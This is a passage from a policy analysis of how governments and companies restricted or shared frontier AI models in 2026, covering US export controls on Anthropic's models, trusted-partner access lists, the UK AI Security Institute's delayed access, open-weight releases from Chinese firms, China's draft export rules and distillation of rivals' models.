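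But the focus on nationality may reflect export law more than the officials' motive. That law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners because it exists to control what leaves the country. Officials who wanted Fable 5 offline quickly may have used the only legal power they had, knowing that Anthropic would probably have to withdraw the model altogether. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted officials' earlier requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

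The government may also have been acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. RUSI's analysis treats the directive partly as a display of power that made an example of Anthropic. But according to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Fable would return to general release as soon as possible. Later that month officials also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them, to restrict a model. A grudge might explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, but not why the government wanted to restrict both.

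Nobody in the government seems to have argued that foreigners would use up scarce computing power. After Anthropic shut everyone out, the chips that ran Fable 5 were free for other work, so the order eased any shortage rather than responding to one.

### Trusted partners

G7 leaders met in France a few days after the shutdown. Chatham House describes attempts there to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries access to the most advanced AI. European leaders also met President Trump, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion.

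A scheme like this would replace a blanket ban with a list of who is allowed access. Chatham House expects talk of such a scheme to make other countries more afraid of falling behind in cyber defence. Most of those countries don't threaten American power, but they would be left out because each new user gives a rival another chance to obtain the model's answers.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5. This first list contained only American organisations. Bove counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies on it, and Anthropic said they operated and defended critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

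| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Selected US organisations |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government was worried about misuse, because 100 known organisations are easier to watch than millions of strangers.

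The absence of foreign organisations from the list is harder to explain. Anthropic had already checked the security of its partners in more than 15 countries, and an electricity company in an allied country was presumably no more likely to misuse Mythos 5 than one in Ohio. The government evidently didn't think foreigners were dangerous as such, since it let a French engineer use the model at an American firm. The exemption is consistent with two motives. The government may have wanted American networks repaired before anyone else's, a preference for its own citizens much like keeping vaccine doses at home. It may also have feared misuse and trusted only organisations that American courts and inspectors could reach.

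### What Anthropic agreed to

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter that Sobhan describes, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate with it on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

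Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in response to the reported weakness. It also promised government evaluators expanded early access to models that matter for national security, staff to help them, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

The new safeguards support the official explanation, because a government worried about misuse should relent once the company finds a better way to block it. But the government also gained earlier access, computing power and a say over later releases. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could cover both safety and advantage. The same day, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If officials saw them that way, they probably didn't separate safety from advantage.

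After the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations on the list and said it was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. In July CNBC reported that the partner lists of Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said that companies took part voluntarily.

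Outsiders cannot check whether a denial like this followed the government's rules, because the rules have not been fully published. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to offer the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The threshold for which models count is classified, according to RUSI, whereas a published law sets out the European Union's powers to examine models. The White House finished the detailed framework for its tests in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

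### GPT-5.6 for a small group

In late June two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

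OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had given the government the participants' names. It also objected to the arrangement becoming normal, because this would keep the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped a wider release would follow a couple of weeks later.

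OpenAI and the government seem to have disagreed about the expected harm from misuse. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found flaws in two web browsers but failed to build a complete working attack by itself. The company concluded that the model was below the highest danger level in its safety policy. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, so it had a reason to make the danger look small. It acknowledged that tests can't anticipate every way of using a model.

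In the announcement, OpenAI also said it planned a much faster version of the model on special chips, which only some customers would get at first because it was still building up capacity. OpenAI cited limited capacity for that version but gave a different reason for restricting the model as a whole, which is fairly good evidence that a lack of computing power did not cause the broader restriction.

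Wanting to stay ahead in AI can also be a reason to share models widely. When a strong Chinese model came out in July, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, warned that this kind of gatekeeping was "how you lose the AI race". On that view, the United States stays ahead by getting as many people as possible to use American models. An official who agreed with Sacks and one who wanted to keep the best tools from rivals could give opposite advice about GPT-5.6, and both could say they were protecting the country's lead.

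### Britain's testers have to wait

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that opened in 2023, tests advanced models to see what they can do and how people might misuse them. AI companies have voluntarily let it do this before release. In April the British counterparts of the National Security Agency said they had access to Mythos through the institute. The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June.

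On 1 September Anthropic released updated versions of both models. Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and said only a set of American organisations could have it for now.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), a British official confirmed the report. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*) counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

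The dispute was about testing. British customers could still use the companies' public models, including Fable 5.1, while the government's experts waited for Mythos 5.1. Only a small team needed access, so supplying it would have cost the companies very little.

A senior American official gave Politico two explanations. One was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The other was "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

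Under the security explanation, making British testers wait for a new model could reduce the risk that software flaws leak before they are fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the model finds 1,000 flaws in software both countries use, and that fixing them takes three weeks. If British testers have the model from the first day, more people know about the flaws before they are fixed, and any of them might leak what they know. But an intelligence agency could also exploit the flaws against other countries during those weeks. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An agency with that purpose would also want as few people as possible to know about the flaws, and would give much the same reasons for the delay.

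Neither keeping an advantage nor preventing misuse is a strong reason to refuse a careful ally. Britain isn't a serious rival to the United States in AI, and the institute exists to reduce misuse. By refusing, the US government also gave up the help of a second team of experts, who might find weaknesses that the first had missed. A wish to go first, or to show who is in charge, is therefore a more plausible motive here than in the earlier cases.

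Officially this was a delay, but for testers a delay can have almost the same effect as a refusal. If the American review had ended the day before a model's launch, the institute would have had no time to test the model before the public got it.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) reported the change but gave no official explanation. The White House may have finished its own checks, given in to British pressure, or decided that the extra testing was worth more than the head start. The companies were not required to resume sharing. Earlier in the month Anthropic had opened a programme through which security professionals could apply for different levels of access to its models, including Mythos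 5.1.

### Models that nobody outside would get

Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 all reached at least some outside users. A company could restrict access further by keeping its strongest model for its own staff.

With Mythos, the danger was that a recipient would misuse the model or let it leak. A company might instead refuse access because it feared what the model itself would do, whoever was using it. The decision rule leaves out this ground, and vetting recipients would do little to reduce the danger.

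Keeping such a model inside the company might reduce the danger, because a company can watch a few thousand of its own users more closely than millions of customers, but some danger would remain. A company that feared only the model's behaviour would therefore also have a reason to stop using it itself. If it kept using the model for research and coding, it would gain an advantage over every competitor that lacked one, whether or not it wanted to.

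If a company kept a model to itself, outsiders would also lose the usual evidence about its motives. When a holder shares with some and refuses others, outsiders can compare the two groups, as with Google and the foreign electricity companies. A model that stays inside the company is closed to friends, rivals and criminals alike, so there are no groups to compare. Outsiders might not even know that the model exists, so they couldn't tell whether the company was keeping a promise to share its best advice.

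## Why are some strong models given away, and how long can the rest be kept back?

On 4 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone can now download the model, and Moonshot can't take it back. Releases like this are the strongest evidence against the view that holders always withhold what could give them an advantage.

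Other companies do the same. Mistral, a French company, released the trillion weights, or parameters, of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

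Most of the important open models now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases by date. All four entries for 2026 come from Moonshot or Z.ai, both Beijing companies, whereas all four for 2023 came from Meta or Mistral.

These companies still keep some information back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data, which another company would need to reproduce the model. Moderna similarly gave up its patents but kept its know-how.

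### Two months behind, or seven

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model lagged behind closed ones. The lag runs from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index of test results to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
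| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures don't show the gap steadily closing, since Llama was almost as close in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro is now. A published model falls further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index and Ergo scored 323, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368.

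Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take, and estimated that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. At that lag, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one.

The lag for hacking is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, downloadable models would have reached a similar level of hacking ability around October or November. This is a rough guess because the figure comes from a single comparison and Mythos may have been an unusually large jump.

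Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking than the model it replaced.

All of these lags probably understate how far open models trail the best models in existence. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models that outsiders can't test.

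### Who uses them

Mozilla has published figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of them. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the developer with the most requests. These figures probably overstate the popularity of open models, because OpenRouter's customers like to shop around and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

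In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to end up in a finished product. The most common complaint, from 27% of developers, was the cost of computing and infrastructure. This supports the earlier point that downloading a model is much easier than running it.

### What a follower gains

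A company in second place has less to lose by sharing. Suppose the leader earns 100 from customers who want the best model, and a follower could earn 10 by selling access to a slightly worse one. If the follower publishes its weights, other firms will host the model more cheaply, and the follower might lose 4 of its 10. Publishing is worthwhile if wider use brings in more than 4 from new customers and investors. In the decision rule, p is low because the leader already has a better model. It isn't zero, because companies at about Moonshot's level, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, can also study Moonshot's model.

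Some of the new users would be hard to win any other way. A European hospital may refuse to send patient records to a server in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. Developers who build their tools around one family of models also have a reason to stay with it, so a popular open model can become a technical standard. However, the evidence that developers get locked in is weak. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, which suggests that switching isn't very hard.

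Governments can gain influence when their countries' models are given away. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes years of official support for open AI as a way to expand China's influence abroad. According to Semafor, Beijing presents its open models to lower-income countries as a tool for development and contrasts them with more restrictive and expensive American ones. The US government evidently takes that influence seriously, since in October it ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the order.

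Giving a model away can also hurt the leader. A closed company can charge far more than its computing costs only while customers have no good substitute. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing fear that AI models will become interchangeable goods, which would be "disastrous" for the leading companies' profit margins. Amazon has another reason to welcome that outcome, because it rents out computing power and can earn money whenever a customer runs a free model in its data centres.

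Competitive advantage can be a reason to share a model as well as to withhold one. Developers who trail the leader use free models to take its customers, and recipients benefit as a side effect. A country that relies on these free models should therefore consider whether a developer would keep releasing them after catching up.

### Will followers stop sharing when they catch up?

If companies publish their weights because they are behind, we would expect them to stop as they catch up. Alibaba's latest model fits this. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed it rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This isn't strong evidence of a change, because Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, when it was further behind.

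Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against the prediction, because it was closer to the leaders at release than any other model in the table and Moonshot still published its weights, 12 days after announcing it. But it was two months behind the leaders. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to publish the weights of the best model in the world, so the prediction remains largely untested.

The Chinese government might make that decision before the companies do. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered both open and closed models, and leaking or stealing the technology might become a national security offence, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About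 China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls would limit adoption of their models abroad, according to TechRepublic.

### What Beijing proposed in October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. The draft was much milder than the July reports had suggested. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters. But models that companies have already published would be exempt, and future open releases would get an automatic licence.

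The rules would treat each kind of access differently, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreigners through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
| Runs it abroad on its own cloud | Easier licensing available |
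| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Restricted |

The Chinese draft puts the fewest restrictions on the kind of access that a holder can cut off at any time. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export.

The ministry gave misuse as a reason for the controls and mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of that technology outright, which fits the explanation.

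Other parts of the plan look more like an attempt to protect a technological lead. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that officials would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, but a dangerous technology doesn't become safe when it stops being advanced. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for cooperation between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This would reward membership, much as the American "trusted partners" scheme would reward chosen allies.

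The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December. In the meantime, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

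The proposal also did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft came out. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold.

China has so far created a way to restrict open models but has not used it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) also interprets the draft as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the supply, without doing so. The government could later make even an automatic licence harder to get. If it did, countries that had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep it, but within a year it would probably be far behind newer models.

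### Is AI harder to withhold than uranium?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nobody can control AI the way governments controlled nuclear weapons. Nuclear suppliers could form an "export cartel" because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and few countries could make either. The article argues that AI developers need nothing comparable. Technical knowledge can spread indefinitely, a trained model is software, and companies want their models widely used because that is how they make money.

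The article makes a second point about what a late copy is worth. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, so keeping a country from its first bomb matters enormously. AI is useful by degrees. A model that is six months old does most of what the newest one does, so a follower can get most of the benefit without ever catching up. (The article allows that a superintelligent system might be an exception.)

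One reply is that a government can control the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But according to the article, smugglers have brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

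Evidence from late 2026 favours the reply, at least in the short run. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a country relied on Moonshot's open models, and each was two months behind the leaders at release, the country's best model would be at most about eight months behind with releases every six months, but up to 14 months behind with releases a year apart. The gap would be larger if the shortage of chips also made each model worse.

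Chip controls do much less to stop people from running a model that is already public than to stop developers from training a new one. Kimi K2.6 fits on three of Nvidia's newest chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three times as many weights, so roughly nine chips should be enough to hold it. Keeping a few dozen chips out of a country is much harder than keeping out the many thousands that a developer needs for training.

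Another reply is that a company can sell access to a hosted model without releasing its weights. The wish for many customers, which AI Frontiers treats as a reason why models will spread, therefore doesn't require a company to give the weights away, though it still has to guard them against theft.

Both replies work better as arguments about delay. Closed companies have kept their weights private, but other companies have matched their public models within two to seven months by building their own. The secrecy around gas centrifuges lasted about 15 years. AI Frontiers says that export controls give a country a window of time, so the disagreement is about how much a few months matter. They probably matter little to a ministry of health, but a great deal to an intelligence agency looking for unpatched flaws in a rival's software.

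### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can also copy some of a strong model's abilities through hosted access, without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This works better if the answers include the working, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the conclusion.

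Training a model on another model's answers can be cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $400,000. The developer still needs a decent model to start from and has to pay for the extra training, but avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged in October 2026 that somebody was attempting this on an industrial scale, using large volumes of requests to extract the reasoning of its Claude models. The company responded by stopping users from editing the record of earlier exchanges, which was one way to get at the reasoning, and by tightening the separation between its older and newer models.

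It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. American companies have an interest in saying that their rivals copied them, and China's commerce ministry, which credits long-term research and investment, has an interest in denying it. The Business Times lists the American crackdown on distillation alongside the chip restrictions as a threat to Chinese development, which suggests that distillation has helped somewhat. It can't be the whole explanation, since anyone with an account can buy answers but only a few companies have come within three months of the leaders.

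Under a sharing pledge, a single reply about malaria would give a rival nothing it wants, but a million replies across every subject could help it build a competing advisor through distillation. So p grows with the number of answers and the range of subjects they cover. This risk exists even if the recipient never trains a model, because a rival could obtain the answers from a careless ministry.

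A holder can reduce this risk by sending only conclusions. In the earlier example of 190 governments with 1,000 hard questions each, the answers would come to almost five trillion tokens with the reasoning included. Sending only a 2,000-token reply to each question would cut the total to 380 million, which is far less useful to a rival. It is also less useful to the governments, because a health ministry would want to see why the advisor recommended one drug over another before giving it to millions of people.
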